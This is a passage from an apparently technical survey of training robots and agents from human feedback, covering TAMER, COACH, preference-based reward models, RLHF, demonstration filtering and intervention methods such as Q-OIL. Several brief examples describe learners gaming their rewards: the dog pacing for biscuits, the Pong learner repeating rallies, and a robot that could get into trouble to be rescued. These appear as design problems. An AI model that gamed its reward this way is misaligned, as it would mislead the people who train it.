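In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues give the example of a dog, Fido, whose owner wants him to follow a garden path into the house without trampling the flowerbeds. The owner gives Fido a biscuit for every step along the path towards the door.

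Suppose first that the dog treats biscuits as a reinforcement learner treats rewards, and tries to collect as many as possible. From the last square before the door, going in earns one more biscuit and ends the supply. Stepping back and forward repeatedly earns a biscuit every second step, which with a discount factor of 0.9 is worth 0.9 + 0.9³ + 0.9⁵ + …, or about 4.7 biscuits. The best policy is therefore to pace up and down the path forever. The owner can prevent this by rewarding only arrival in the house, or by punishing each backward step enough to cancel the gain. But in three sets of experiments, Ho and colleagues found that people strongly tend to use rewards and punishments to signal which actions are right, not as quantities for the learner to maximise.

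Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, treat praise as a judgement of an action's long-run value. A trainer who praises an action has already considered where it leads, so the learner doesn't need to add up future praise. Their method, TAMER, fits a function Ĥ(s, a) that predicts the person's feedback on action a in state s. In its basic form, TAMER always takes the action with the highest prediction. For example, if a trainer gives a dog a biscuit for each step forward along the path to a house and none for stepping back, Ĥ learns to predict a biscuit only for stepping forward, so the dog walks straight into the house.

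*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) presents COACH, a method that treats human feedback as an estimate of an action's advantage, meaning how much better or worse the action is than what the learner usually does. COACH makes an action more likely after praise and less likely after criticism, in proportion to the strength of the feedback, without trying to predict that feedback.

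TAMER and COACH come apart when the owner's standards rise. Suppose the dog can reach the house through the flowers, by a detour around them or along the path, and that these routes have long-run values of 0, 0.6 and 1. An owner whose feedback follows the advantage would judge them like this:

| Route | Feedback while the dog usually tramples the flowers | Feedback once the dog usually takes the path |
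|---|---|---|
| Through the flowers | 0 | −1 |
| Detour | +0.6 | −0.4 |
| Path | +1 | 0 |

A dog's owner may praise a detour as partial progress and later scold the dog for taking it. Under COACH, the praise leads the dog away from the flowers, and the scolding then leads it to the path. TAMER treats the praise (+0.6) and the scolding (−0.4) as measurements of the same fixed value, so after equal numbers of each, its estimate would be about +0.1.

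MacGlashan and colleagues tested whether people judge this way by asking online participants to train a virtual dog, using a slider that ran from −50 (a mild electric shock) to 50 (praise and treats). The dog's behaviour was scripted. In the first two rounds it was bad, alright or good, depending on the group, and in the third it was always "alright", meaning that the dog took a detour. The average feedback for the same first step of the third round was +9.8 from people who had previously seen bad behaviour, −18.3 from those who had seen alright behaviour and −10.8 from those who had seen good behaviour.

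Feedback therefore depends on what the learner did before, which contradicts TAMER's assumption, but it doesn't quite match the advantage either. An action the dog always takes has an advantage of zero, yet people who saw the same detour three times in a row gave it clearly negative feedback, perhaps because they expected improvement.

MacGlashan and colleagues also trained a small wheeled robot that chose one of five movements every 33 milliseconds. With COACH, it learned five behaviours, such as following a ball, in under two minutes each. With TAMER, it learned only the three simplest and tended to forget them. In one test with TAMER, the trainer rewarded the robot with many rapid button presses for staying still near a ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed still, but when the trainer rewarded this with a single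 press, it drove forward. Because one press was weaker feedback than the earlier burst, TAMER lowered its predicted feedback for staying below that for moving. Under COACH, any praise for staying makes staying more likely. The trainer was one of the researchers and used teaching strategies that COACH was designed to exploit.

Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, found that COACH can learn suboptimal behaviour whether the feedback represents a reward, a judgement about the right action or an advantage. They proposed a variant that provably converges for all three, which is useful in practice because a new trainer may not know which kind of feedback the method expects.

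### Training with scores in real time

Feedback also arrives late. If a system takes 20 actions a second and a person presses a button two seconds after a mistake, the system has taken about 40 more actions by then. TAMER spreads the credit or blame over recent actions, according to the probability that the person was responding to each one.

Knox and Stone tested TAMER, which learns from human scores, with nine people training a program to play Tetris. By the third game, the program cleared an average of about 66 lines, while most of the other learning methods they listed had learned almost nothing by then. The best of those methods eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, far more than TAMER at its peak, but only after thousands of games.

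The original TAMER used a simple linear model, which can't make much of raw images. Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, replaced it with a neural network and tested it on the Atari game Bowling. The input was the two latest screen images, 51,200 numbers in all. A network trained beforehand, without any human feedback, compressed them to 100. A second network learned to predict the person's score h by minimising

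w · (Ĥ(s, a) − h)²

where w is the probability that the score referred to that action. Warnell and colleagues assumed that a person responds between 0.2 and 4 seconds after the action, with every delay in that range equally likely. At about 20 actions a second, each score therefore applied to roughly 76 actions. The system also stored the scores and trained on them repeatedly, since people gave only about 1,000 in a session.

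Nine people each trained a player for 15 minutes, after a 10-minute practice session. On average, the players overtook their trainers' own bowling scores after seven minutes, and six of the nine finished better than their trainers. Two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms learned nothing useful in the same 15 minutes. The players could exceed their trainers' skill, which limits learning by imitation, because anyone can see how many pins have fallen, whether or not they can bowl.

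Bowling suits the method unusually well because a throw involves few important decisions and its result is visible within seconds. Trainers tended to wait for the pins to fall before judging, and a version that assumed quicker reactions did worse. Warnell and colleagues tested no other game, so their results don't show how the method would perform on a task like folding laundry, where a bad grasp may cause trouble minutes later. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended COACH in a similar way, and the extended version learned from raw images in the game Minecraft.

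More recent work has kept the real-time score but changed how training uses it. In *GUIDE* (2024), the person gives a continuous score while watching, and a model trained on those scores takes over the scoring when the person leaves. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) also corrects for changes in the person's standards over time. It compares scores only within a short time window and keeps only which behaviour the person preferred.

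### From comparisons to a reward model

People can also state such preferences directly. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people two video clips of the learner, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. They had found that people compare clips more consistently than they score them.

From these answers, a neural network called a reward model learns to assign a reward to each step. Let R₁ and R₂ be the total predicted rewards of the two clips. The model assumes that the person prefers the first clip with probability

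P(1 preferred to 2) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

The probability depends only on the difference between the totals. It is 50% when they are equal and approaches 100% as R₁ increases relative to the other total. The same kind of formula converts two chess players' ratings into the probability that one beats the other. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise −log P for the choices people made. A tie counts as half a vote for each clip, and the system discards pairs that the person can't compare.

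Suppose the reward model watches two clips of the drone from the first section, each three steps long. It gives the steps of clip A rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and those of clip B 0.4, 0.1 and −0.5. The totals are 1 and 0, so the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 2.72 / (2.72 + 1), or 73%. If the person does choose A, the loss is −log 0.73 = 0.31, and the model changes only a little. If they choose B, the loss is −log 0.27 = 1.31. A training step then pushes A's total down and B's up, each in proportion to the 0.73 by which the prediction was wrong. If the totals moved by exactly that amount, they would become 0.27 and 0.73, and the model would now give B a 61% chance. (In a real network the change is less direct, because the same parameters determine the rewards for every other clip.)

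The person never says which step of clip B was good. The model infers this from many comparisons by finding step rewards that explain as many of the choices as possible. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers the 73% to 71% and keeps a mistake on an obvious pair from distorting the rewards too much.

Three processes run at the same time. The policy practises, and ordinary reinforcement learning trains it to maximise the predicted reward. The system picks pairs of clips from this practice and sends them to a person. Three reward models train on all the answers so far, and the system averages their predictions. It chooses the pairs on which the models disagree most, but on some tasks this did worse than choosing pairs at random.

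| Task | Comparisons | Human time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 each | Roughly half an hour to an hour each | Close to training on the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | About 5 hours each | Mixed: better than the true reward on one game, well short on others |
| One-legged robot doing backflips | 900 | Under an hour | Repeated backflips, landing upright |
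| Two-legged robot running on one leg | 800 | Under an hour | Learned |
| Racing car keeping level with other cars | About 1,300 | About an hour | Learned, but changes of background confused it |

The last three tasks are the most interesting, because it is hard to write a reward function for a backflip and nobody could demonstrate one by controlling the robot's joints. They are also the least independent test, because the researchers judged the robot's behavior themselves. Contractors judged the Atari games and most of the standard robot tasks after reading one or two sentences of instructions.

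Human judgement sometimes worked better than the task's own reward. In the racing game Enduro, a learner that explores at random rarely overtakes anyone and so rarely scores. People gave credit for any progress towards overtaking, and a learner trained on their comparisons outperformed one trained on the score. In Q*bert, a learner trained on human comparisons never passed the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. On most games, human comparisons were about as useful as, or slightly less useful than, those of a program that compared clips by their true score. Where they were less useful, disagreement between contractors may be one reason.

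The method saves human time, since people saw less than 1% of what the learner did, but it needs a great deal of machine practice. Warnell and colleagues point out that the learner needed around 10 million steps in a simulator, compared with a few thousand for Deep TAMER.

### Why the reward model needs fresh comparisons

A reward model is reliable only for behaviour like that in the clips people have compared. Early clips come from an unskilled policy. As the policy improves, it reaches situations that nobody has judged, and the reward model has to extrapolate their rewards. Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse, because it steers the policy towards whatever the reward model rates highly, including behaviour it overrates.

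Christiano and colleagues tested this by collecting all the comparisons at the start of training, and the results were poor. In Pong, the learner sometimes worked out how to avoid losing points but not how to win them, and it kept up extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. This is probably because an untrained player mostly loses points, so the early clips show many lost points and few won ones. The comparisons in this test came from a program that knew the true score, so human error can't have been the cause.

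The remedy resembles DAgger because people judge the states the current policy reaches. Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons throughout training, but the rate fell by about half each time the number of steps doubled. This gives the reward model a good start and still lets it adjust as the policy changes. GUIDE's learned substitute for the trainer seems to face the same risk, since the policy keeps changing after the person leaves. Fresh comparisons can't correct a fault that the judge doesn't notice, such as behaviour that only looks successful.

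### Language models and computer-operating agents

The approach is now best known from language models, where it is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces many of today's techniques to this early work, including TAMER, COACH and the Atari experiments. In language models, the prompt replaces the observation and the written response replaces the clip. People choose the better of two responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to write responses with a high predicted reward. Developers usually begin with behaviour cloning on written examples, so the order of training is similar to the one Waytowich and colleagues proposed for robots.

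Text is easier in some ways. The two responses being compared answer the same prompt, whereas Christiano and colleagues' clips generally began in different situations. A bad response during training also does no physical damage.

Agents that operate a computer are closer to robots, because each click changes what appears on the screen next. A demonstration consists of screenshots and the person's recorded clicks and keystrokes. As with the drone, a success or failure label for the whole task doesn't show which click was wrong. Some clicks, such as those that send an email or pay a bill, are hard to undo, so practising on live accounts carries risks that writing text does not.

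### Judging, showing and taking over

Evaluation asks less of the person than the other kinds of input, but it also provides less information and less protection.

| Input | Skill required | Typical rate | Safety while the policy learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Performing the whole task | For the drone, 630 recorded steps a minute | The person is in control during recording, but not when the policy first acts |
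| Intervention | Noticing trouble in time and recovering from it | The same rate, but only during takeovers | The person can prevent damage |
| Evaluation | Recognising good behaviour | About 12 to 20 comparisons a minute, or 70 scores with Deep TAMER | The judgement comes after the action |

The difference in skill is visible even among technically trained people. In *How to Train Your Robots?* (2025), 12 computer science and engineering students practised controlling a robot arm until they felt ready to record demonstrations. They needed more practice when they teleoperated the arm than when they guided it by hand. Hand-guiding is tiring, though. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), people who answered preference questions rated the physical demand at 3.8 on average, compared with 31.7 for people who corrected a robot by moving its arm. These were separate groups of 12, and the data for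 the group that moved the arm came from an earlier study. Making the corrections with a joystick would presumably have narrowed the gap.

The rates in the table exaggerate the advantage of demonstrations, because consecutive joystick commands are usually similar. A better measure is how far each piece of feedback narrows down what the person might want. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured this for a small simulated task by checking which reward functions remained possible after each kind of feedback. With only five pieces of feedback, demonstrations ruled out the most reward functions and emergency stops the fewest. If a demonstrator always chooses the best of four possible actions, each step shows that the chosen action is at least as good as the other three, so ten steps provide 30 such facts, while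 a comparison of two rollouts provides one.

In Larian and colleagues' analysis, comparisons ruled out the most when feedback was unlimited, followed by corrections, demonstrations and emergency stops. A good demonstrator shows only good behaviour, but a comparison can also show which of two bad rollouts is worse. Cui and colleagues note that a learner can use rankings to outperform its teacher, since neither option has to be the best possible. However, Larian and colleagues' analysis counts pieces of feedback, and a demonstration usually takes much longer than a comparison. Cui and colleagues found no standard measure of teaching cost that covers every kind of input, so there is no general way to compare a minute of judging with a minute of flying.

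Evaluation is weakest on safety. A person who can only say "bad" can't stop a drone from hitting the ground, and the learner may have to crash several times before it learns not to. Waytowich and colleagues therefore regard interventions as especially important for drones and ground robots that learn in the real world. In a simulator or a text conversation, where failures do little harm, people can rely on evaluations from the start.

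## When people give inconsistent input

Two pilots landing the same drone will send different commands, and one pilot's commands will differ from flight to flight. These differences have at least four sources.

Some inconsistency is random, as when a hand trembles or a thumb slips on the joystick. Differences in skill are systematic, since a novice teleoperator is slower and misses more grasps on nearly every attempt. People may also use different strategies that work equally well, such as picking up a cup by the handle or by the rim. Even the same person's input changes over time. Operators improve with practice, tire after hours of work, and need a moment to adapt to the robot's position when they take over mid-task. People's standards change too, as when those training a virtual dog scored the same detour differently depending on the dog's earlier behavior.

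### Why averaging fails

With enough data, purely random error mostly averages out. If every driver means to steer +0.5 and misses slightly in either direction, a network that minimises squared error learns to steer about +0.5, because the average of their inputs has the smallest squared error.

Different strategies defeat this. Suppose an obstacle stands in the middle of the road. Half the drivers pass it on the left by steering −0.5, and half pass it on the right by steering +0.5. The average squared error of a command a is

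½(a + 0.5)² + ½(a − 0.5)² = a² + 0.25

The error is smallest at a = 0, so the network steers straight into the obstacle. The error for that command is 0.25, compared with 0.5 for copying either group of drivers exactly. Recruiting more drivers does not change this, and a 60:40 split in favour of the right only moves the command to 0.1.

The conflict lasts only while the car could still go either way. Once it has moved left, the camera shows the obstacle on its right, and every driver who was in that position passed on the left. *MARS Policy* (Jia, An and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a navigation task that has several good routes at its junctions but only one through its narrow gate. A policy without randomness usually settled on one route, but it sometimes averaged the routes and hit an obstacle.

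### Policies that can hold several strategies

A mixture policy outputs several bell curves instead of one command. Each curve has a centre, a width and a weight, and the network trains with the log loss. In the obstacle example, it can put half the weight at −0.5 and half at +0.5. If both curves have a standard deviation of 0.1, steering +0.5 is about 130,000 times as likely as steering 0.

Mixtures have two weaknesses. The designer has to choose the number of curves in advance, and a policy that draws a fresh command at every step can keep switching sides. If both sides stayed equally likely for ten steps, the probability of the car picking the same side every time would be 2 × 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.2%.

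*Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) trains a network to generate a whole sequence of actions at once from random noise. Training adds noise to a demonstrated sequence, and the network learns to predict that noise from the observation and the noisy actions. In use, the policy starts from pure noise, subtracts part of the noise it predicts, adds a little fresh noise and repeats. Ten rounds took about a tenth of a second. The starting noise helps determine which strategy the policy follows, and generating a whole sequence helps the robot stick to it. In one test, a robot pushing a T-shaped block could go round it on either side. The diffusion policy learned both routes and kept to one in each rollout, whereas a mixture policy favoured one side and another earlier method failed to commit to either.

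Flow matching, which several recent vision-language-action models use, follows a smooth path from noise to action. Let a₀ be random noise and a₁ a demonstrated action. A point on the straight line between them is

a_τ = (1 − τ)a₀ + τa₁

where τ runs from 0 to 1. The network learns to predict the direction of travel, a₁ − a₀, from the observation, a_τ and τ. In use, it starts from a random point and follows the predicted direction in small steps.

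This training also uses squared error, so the network still averages, but it averages directions separately at each point along the path, and the point's position gives information about which way the driver went. In the obstacle example, with noise of standard deviation 1, a point at +0.3 halfway along (τ = 0.5) has a 65% probability of coming from a driver who went right. At τ = 0.8, the same point has a 99.8% probability. Paths therefore end at +0.5 if they start above zero and at −0.5 if they start below it, and only a path that starts at exactly zero hits the obstacle.

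Random starting points slow training, so Jia and colleagues add noise mainly where demonstrations with similar recent movements later diverge. On four real tasks, this raised the average success rate by 16.67% over ordinary flow matching and cut the computing delay by 83.20%.

How often robots need this ability is in dispute. Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025), in *Much Ado About Noising*, gave squared-error policies the same network architectures as flow policies and compared them on 28 benchmarks. The two did about equally well on most, and flow was clearly better only on a few tasks that demand high precision. In the obstacle example, starting from zero noise or averaging many sampled actions would cause a crash. On three benchmarks, neither did much harm:

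| Task | Success, random start | Success, zero start | Success, average of 64 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing the T-shaped block | 97% | 97% | 95% |
| Kitchen tasks | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| Hanging a tool | 80% | 78% | 76% |

Pan and colleagues think the policies did not learn separate strategies because the data are sparse. Observations contain so many numbers that two people rarely record conflicting actions in nearly the same situation, so a network can learn to go left in one situation and right in a slightly different one. They attribute flow's advantage to computing the action in several steps, each with its own training target, and to the noise added during training. A two-step policy that used no randomness when run did essentially as well as flow.

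When Pan and colleagues replaced the human demonstrations with data from a deterministic policy, the lead of flow training over squared-error training shrank from 20 percentage points to 8. Hidden variation in the human data may explain part of the lead, but not all of it. Pan and colleagues agree that when the same state really does have two correct actions, a policy trained with squared error outputs something between them. They leave open how often this happens when one policy learns many tasks, where more people and more data could produce more conflicts.

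### One skilled operator or six of mixed skill

*What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021) compared data from one experienced teleoperator with data from six people, using simulated tasks. The study became a standard benchmark under the name robomimic. For each task, the experienced operator gave 200 demonstrations and each of the six gave 50. The researchers classed two of the six as better, two as adequate and two as worse. The table shows success rates for fitting a square nut onto a rod. "With memory" means a recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier observations.

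| Training data | Plain cloning | Cloning with memory |
|---|---|---|
| 100 demonstrations from the two better operators | 58.7% | 66.0% |
| The same 100, plus 100 from the two worse operators | 46.7% | 73.3% |
| The same 100, plus 100 from the two adequate operators | 56.7% | 74.0% |
| All 300 from the six operators | 52.7% | 78.0% |
| 200 from the experienced operator | 78.7% | 84.0% |

The worse operators' data hurt the policy without memory but helped the one with memory almost as much as the adequate operators' data did. This is probably because the policy with memory can use recent movements to tell which operator or strategy it is following, so it doesn't have to average over all of them. Both policies still did best with the experienced operator's data, even though it had 100 fewer demonstrations. The rates average the best test result from each of three training runs, so they are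 somewhat optimistic.

The policies normally had mixture outputs. When the policy with memory was trained on data from all six operators for a task in which two arms pass a hammer, replacing the mixture with a single action cut its success rate by 58% in relative terms. This fits the steering example, but the mixture may also have helped training in other ways, as Pan and colleagues found for flow.

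Labeling data with rewards doesn't guarantee that a method will separate good data from bad. For each of 100 starting positions, one operator recorded a successful placement of a can and a failure in which the can flew out of the bin. After training on both, cloning with memory succeeded 70% of the time. BCQ and CQL, two reinforcement-learning methods that train on stored data, succeeded only 44.7% and 6.0% of the time, even though they had the success labels.

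### Filtering demonstrations

One way to handle uneven skill is to remove the worst demonstrations. Some recent filters use only the robot's motion to find them. *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026) ranks demonstrations by the frequencies in their motion, because inexperienced operators make more jerky corrections. This takes little effort because nobody has to run a policy. *Learning from the Best* (2026) uses a smoothness measure from rehabilitation medicine and reports a 16% higher success rate on the hammer task after training on only 50 of the 300 demonstrations.

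Smoothness is a poor measure of a demonstration's quality when a person smoothly does the wrong thing. In *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics*, Bedi (2026) tested seven quality scores on a simulated pick-and-place task in which 40% of the demonstrations were faulty. In one version, the faults were mostly shaky movements and early endings. Training on all the demonstrations gave 55.3% success, and filtering out statistical outliers raised this to 71.3%, close to the 72.0% achieved with a perfect filter. In the other version, the gripper let go of the object on the way to the goal. The table shows how well five filters handled this fault. Detection is the chance that a clean demonstration scores higher than a faulty one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

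| Filter | Detection | Success after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 36.0% |
| Smoothness | 0.24 | 27.3% |
| Outliers in the actions | 0.54 | 35.3% |
| Agreement of the robot's path with the whole dataset | 0.76 | 37.3% |
| Distance to the most similar demonstrations | 0.86 | 48.0% |
| Perfect filter | 1 | 62.7% |

The smoothness score ranked most faulty demonstrations above clean ones. The best real filter recovered less than half of the lost success, and a filter with only slightly worse detection recovered almost none. Bedi's explanation is that shaking averages out over many demonstrations, while a wrong action at a particular moment doesn't. But Bedi also designed the early release to show in the robot's path and not in its actions, which helps explain why the action-based scores missed it. With three training runs per filter, the drop from 36.0% to 27.3% could be due to chance.

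Other filters ask what each demonstration does to the trained policy. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, train a policy on everything, run it 25 to 100 times, and give each rollout R = +1 for success or −1 for failure. They then score a demonstration by

influence = average over rollouts of (R / H) · Σ I

where H is the number of steps. I estimates how much extra weight on one demonstrated step would raise the probability of one action in the rollout, and the sum covers every such pair of steps. A demonstration that encouraged the actions in failed rollouts gets a negative score, and the filter removes it.

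On robomimic data, a filter designed to find high-quality demonstrations selected the ones people had rated highest. Policies trained on CUPID's selections still performed as well or better, so the highest-rated demonstrations aren't always the most useful. *Quality over Quantity* (2026) uses a similar influence calculation and reports success rates up to 23.2% higher in simulation and 30.0% higher on real robots than filters based on states and actions.

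### How good are human corrections?

Corrections start in states where the robot is already doing badly, so they may be worse than the same person's demonstrations. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) measured this with eight people familiar with teleoperation. Each person supervised a simulated arm as it trained with HIL-SERL on three robomimic tasks: lifting a cube, moving a can and fitting the square nut. The 24 runs produced about 200,000 steps, and people controlled the arm for about 40,000 of them.

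To judge the actions, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train a reference policy for each task, along with two value functions, V*(s) for states and Q*(s, a) for actions.

People usually took over after the robot's progress over the preceding steps, V*(sₜ) − V*(sₜ₋ₖ), had been flat or falling, rather than after a single bad action. By Q*, the robot's actions were about as good in the states where people took over as elsewhere. RLIF's theory, in contrast, assumes that people react to the robot's current action.

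The corrections were often poor. Because the only reward comes at the end, the researchers could convert values into steps left to the goal. On average, a correcting action left 3.16 times as many steps as the best action, compared with 1.91 times for demonstrations. In 30.1% of the intervention segments, the robot ended further from success than it began. Depending on the participant, the person's action had a higher Q* than the robot's in 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

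These figures depend on a learned scoring function, Q*, that favours one way of doing the task. If the reference policy grasps an object from the right, Q* may give a low score to a person who is setting up an equally good grasp from the left. Teegavarapu and colleagues think differences in strategy explain much of the gap between people's corrections and the actions the final policies favoured in the same states. The percentages therefore reflect both lack of skill and differences in strategy. They also come from an interface that let people move, open and close the gripper but not rotate it.

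### The progress model of takeovers

Researchers often test new methods with simulated supervisors, which can mislead them if real people behave differently. Teegavarapu and colleagues propose a simulated supervisor that takes over with probability α if

V*(sₜ) − V*(sₜ₋ₖ) < δ

and with a different probability, β, otherwise. The best fit to the human data looked back nine steps and had α = 0.599 and δ = −0.158. Since δ is negative, the fitted model reacts to lost ground rather than to a mere standstill.

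They tested how well this model predicted takeovers in data that they had not used to fit it:

| Model of the supervisor | Predicted takeovers that were real | Real takeovers predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Reacts to lack of progress | 17.5% | 60.6% |
| Reacts to a bad current action | 11.4% | 44.9% |
| Takes over at random, at the human rate | 8.4% | 8.4% |

The progress model did best, but more than four out of five takeovers it predicted did not happen.

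The progress model did much better at predicting which training methods would work. Four people supervised six methods on the cube and can tasks, in 48 runs. The researchers ranked the methods by their final success rates and repeated the comparison with each simulated supervisor. The progress model's ranking exactly matched the ranking from human supervisors (rank correlation 1.0).

A random ranking of the six methods would match with a probability of about 0.14% (1 in 720), but the evidence is weaker than this suggests. Three of the methods are closely related: Q-OIL, Q-OIL without its imitation term, and the combination of imitation and reinforcement learning that Q-OIL extends. HIL-SERL and RLIF both failed to learn in the time allowed, so their order may depend on small differences. The researchers also fitted the model to people supervising the same kinds of task. The human ranking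 is based on only four people, and results from another four could easily have swapped two neighbouring methods, which would lower the correlation to 0.94. The result makes the progress model a reasonable choice for simulations, though a test with new tasks and methods would be more convincing.

### Q-OIL's two critics

The training method treats a correction as a hint about where to explore. Every step under human control earns a small bonus b, which was 0.025 in the simulated tasks and 0.1 in later tests with two-armed robots.

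If a single critic learned from this bonus, its value would spread back to earlier states. With b = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, a 20-step takeover would collect bonuses worth about 1.8 at its start, more than the reward of 1 for finishing the task. The robot could then learn to get into trouble in order to be rescued. Q-OIL therefore trains two critics:

- The task critic moves towards r + γQ_task(s′, a′), as usual.
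- The optimistic critic moves towards r + bonus + γQ_task(s′, a′).

The optimistic critic uses the task critic's estimate of future return, so each bonus counts only for the step that received it. The policy maximises the optimistic critic's estimate, and a weak imitation term pulls it towards the human actions. As takeovers become rarer, they make up a smaller share of the training data, so the bonus has less influence.

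With the two critics, success was stable for bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5, but with a single critic it fell as the bonus grew. Q-OIL also outperformed the other methods in simulation with the four human supervisors. On three real tasks with a single-armed robot, its success rates were 10% to 50% higher and it needed almost 30% less human effort.

Teegavarapu and colleagues then used it to improve a pretrained vision-language-action model on two tasks that require two arms. The comparison method combined imitation and reinforcement learning without the bonus.

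| Task | Success, rival | Success, Q-OIL | Steps under human control, rival | Steps under human control, Q-OIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket | 0% | 50% | 25.2% | 18.1% |
| Pour coffee beans from a test tube | 30% | 70% | 23.8% | 10.7% |

The coffee figures come from ten test runs per method. A single person supervised training on the three single-arm tasks, so those results can't show how well Q-OIL works with different people. A simulation that varied the quality of the corrections is more informative. HG-DAgger was competitive with Q-OIL when a perfect program gave the corrections. Q-OIL's lead was largest when the corrections were weakest, as we would expect if its advantage comes from not copying them too closely.

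### Other ways to use imperfect corrections

Taking over a humanoid robot is harder than taking over a robot arm. In *ROVE*, an operator wears motion-capture equipment and a headset, and has to match their whole body and both hands to the robot's pose. Even skilled operators hesitate or pull back a hand at first. *ROVE* therefore divides each run into the robot's own actions, the operator's adaptation and the recovery, and doesn't assume that any of the operator's actions are good.

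Each step has a reward of −1, and a penalty of 500 applies at the end of the adaptation stage. The value function is made deliberately optimistic by weighting its prediction errors by w when the observed outcome is better than predicted and by 1 − w when it is worse. Suppose a state leads equally often to a recovery worth −100 and a fumble worth −300. Ordinary averaging gives −200, but w = 0.9 gives −120, which is closer to what a good operator achieves from that state. Fumbles then have a negative advantage. As in RECAP, the policy learns from actions labelled by their advantage, but here a correction gets a positive label only if its advantage warrants one.

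Over three rounds, the success rate rose from 45.0% to 80.0% for erasing a whiteboard and from 56.7% to 86.7% for putting bread into a toaster. HG-DAgger, which copied all the corrections, did worse on both tasks than a policy trained only on demonstrations, and it often hesitated as the operators had. The placement of the penalty may also matter. In a variant of the whiteboard test, success fell from 65% to 50% when the penalty was moved from the end of the adaptation stage to the moment of takeover, but with 20 trials that is a difference of only three successes.

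Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, treat a takeover as a comparison: the person preferred their own action to the one the robot proposed. The policy's action should therefore move towards the person's action and away from the rejected one. A learned gate between 0 and 1 controls how strongly. In states where people intervened, its target is

σ(Q(s, person's action) − Q(s, current policy's action))

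where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the two actions are equally good, the target is 0.5. Because success earns 1 and everything else 0, the values should differ by at most about 1, which keeps the target between roughly 0.27 and 0.73. The gate thus adjusts the person's influence in these states but doesn't switch it off. Elsewhere, training pushes the gate towards 0.

On a real robot arm, OHP-RL pressed a bell in 100% of tests, pushed a ball to its goal in 70% and moved a sandbag in 68%. The best rival methods reached 100%, 46% and 66%. In another test, people only moved the arm out of unsafe areas and no longer guided it towards the sandbag. OHP-RL's success rate fell from 68% to 52%, while that of SILRI, a rival method that partly imitates corrections, fell from 66% to 30%.

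People can give a useful comparison more easily than a useful demonstration, because their action only has to be better than the robot's, not the best possible. But according to Teegavarapu and colleagues, only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections were better than the robot's action. Preferences inferred from takeovers are therefore noisy too, and OHP-RL still needs the task reward. Without it, its success rate at pressing the bell fell to 34%.

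### When people disagree about what is good

Evaluations vary for the same reasons as actions. In the formula that Christiano and colleagues use for comparisons, a person has a 73% chance of preferring a clip whose total reward is 1 higher than the other's. Two people who both follow the formula would choose the same clip 61% of the time (0.73² + 0.27²), or 91% of the time if the difference in reward is 3. These figures are calculated from the formula, not measured from real raters. An agreement rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how close in reward the clips in each pair were. A system that asks about pairs for which its reward models give conflicting predictions may well get low agreement even from careful people.

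Low agreement can also mean that people want different things. Suppose 70% of raters always prefer a fast robot to a gentle one, and 30% always prefer the gentle one. Two raters chosen at random agree 58% of the time, as often as they would if every rater chose the fast robot 70% of the time. In both cases the reward model learns a mild preference for speed, and the resulting policy may ignore the minority. Asking each person the same question twice would distinguish the cases, because people with firm tastes would repeat their answers.

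Agreement about when to take over is also hard to measure. Each participant in the Q-OIL study supervised a different learner, so the data can't show whether two people would have intervened at the same moment.

### When variety helps

An unusual demonstration can show a strategy that still works when conditions change, yet filters often treat such demonstrations as bad. Agia and colleagues recorded demonstrations in which a robot tucked a recycling bin under a receptacle, sliding it twice as often as picking it up and placing it. They then changed how weight was distributed in the bin, which the cameras could not detect and which made sliding unreliable. A policy trained on all the data always slid the bin and failed every time. A policy trained on demonstrations selected by CUPID used pick-and-place more often and succeeded 84% to 88% of the time. Filters that favoured consistent demonstrations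 rated pick-and-place lower because it varied more, and policies trained on their selections kept sliding the bin.

Varied demonstrations widen coverage when they add sensible actions in states the policy may reach. A weaker operator who misses a grasp and tries again records a recovery that an expert's data may lack. This is one possible reason why the worse operators' data helped the policy with memory. The small random pushes that Zhang and colleagues recommend during demonstrations have a similar effect. Worse actions in states the data already cover add noise. Releasing the gripper early is more harmful than noise, because it teaches the policy to drop the object.

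Whether variety in demonstrations helps or harms depends on the policy and the task. Demonstrations that pass an obstacle on both sides can harm a policy that can output only one command, but they give a flow-matching policy a second route. When Agia and colleagues filtered robomimic data from the six operators, removing some demonstrations improved performance on the hammer task, but removing almost any demonstration hurt performance on the square-nut task. About 15% of the data was enough for lifting a cube.

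Testing the trained policy is a better way to choose which demonstrations to keep than judging how they look, but the result depends on the test conditions. CUPID could favour pick-and-place because it used rollouts with the altered bin. If sliding had succeeded in every rollout, there would have been no failures to attribute to the sliding demonstrations, and CUPID might well have discarded the rarer pick-and-place ones.

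## When deployment differs from training

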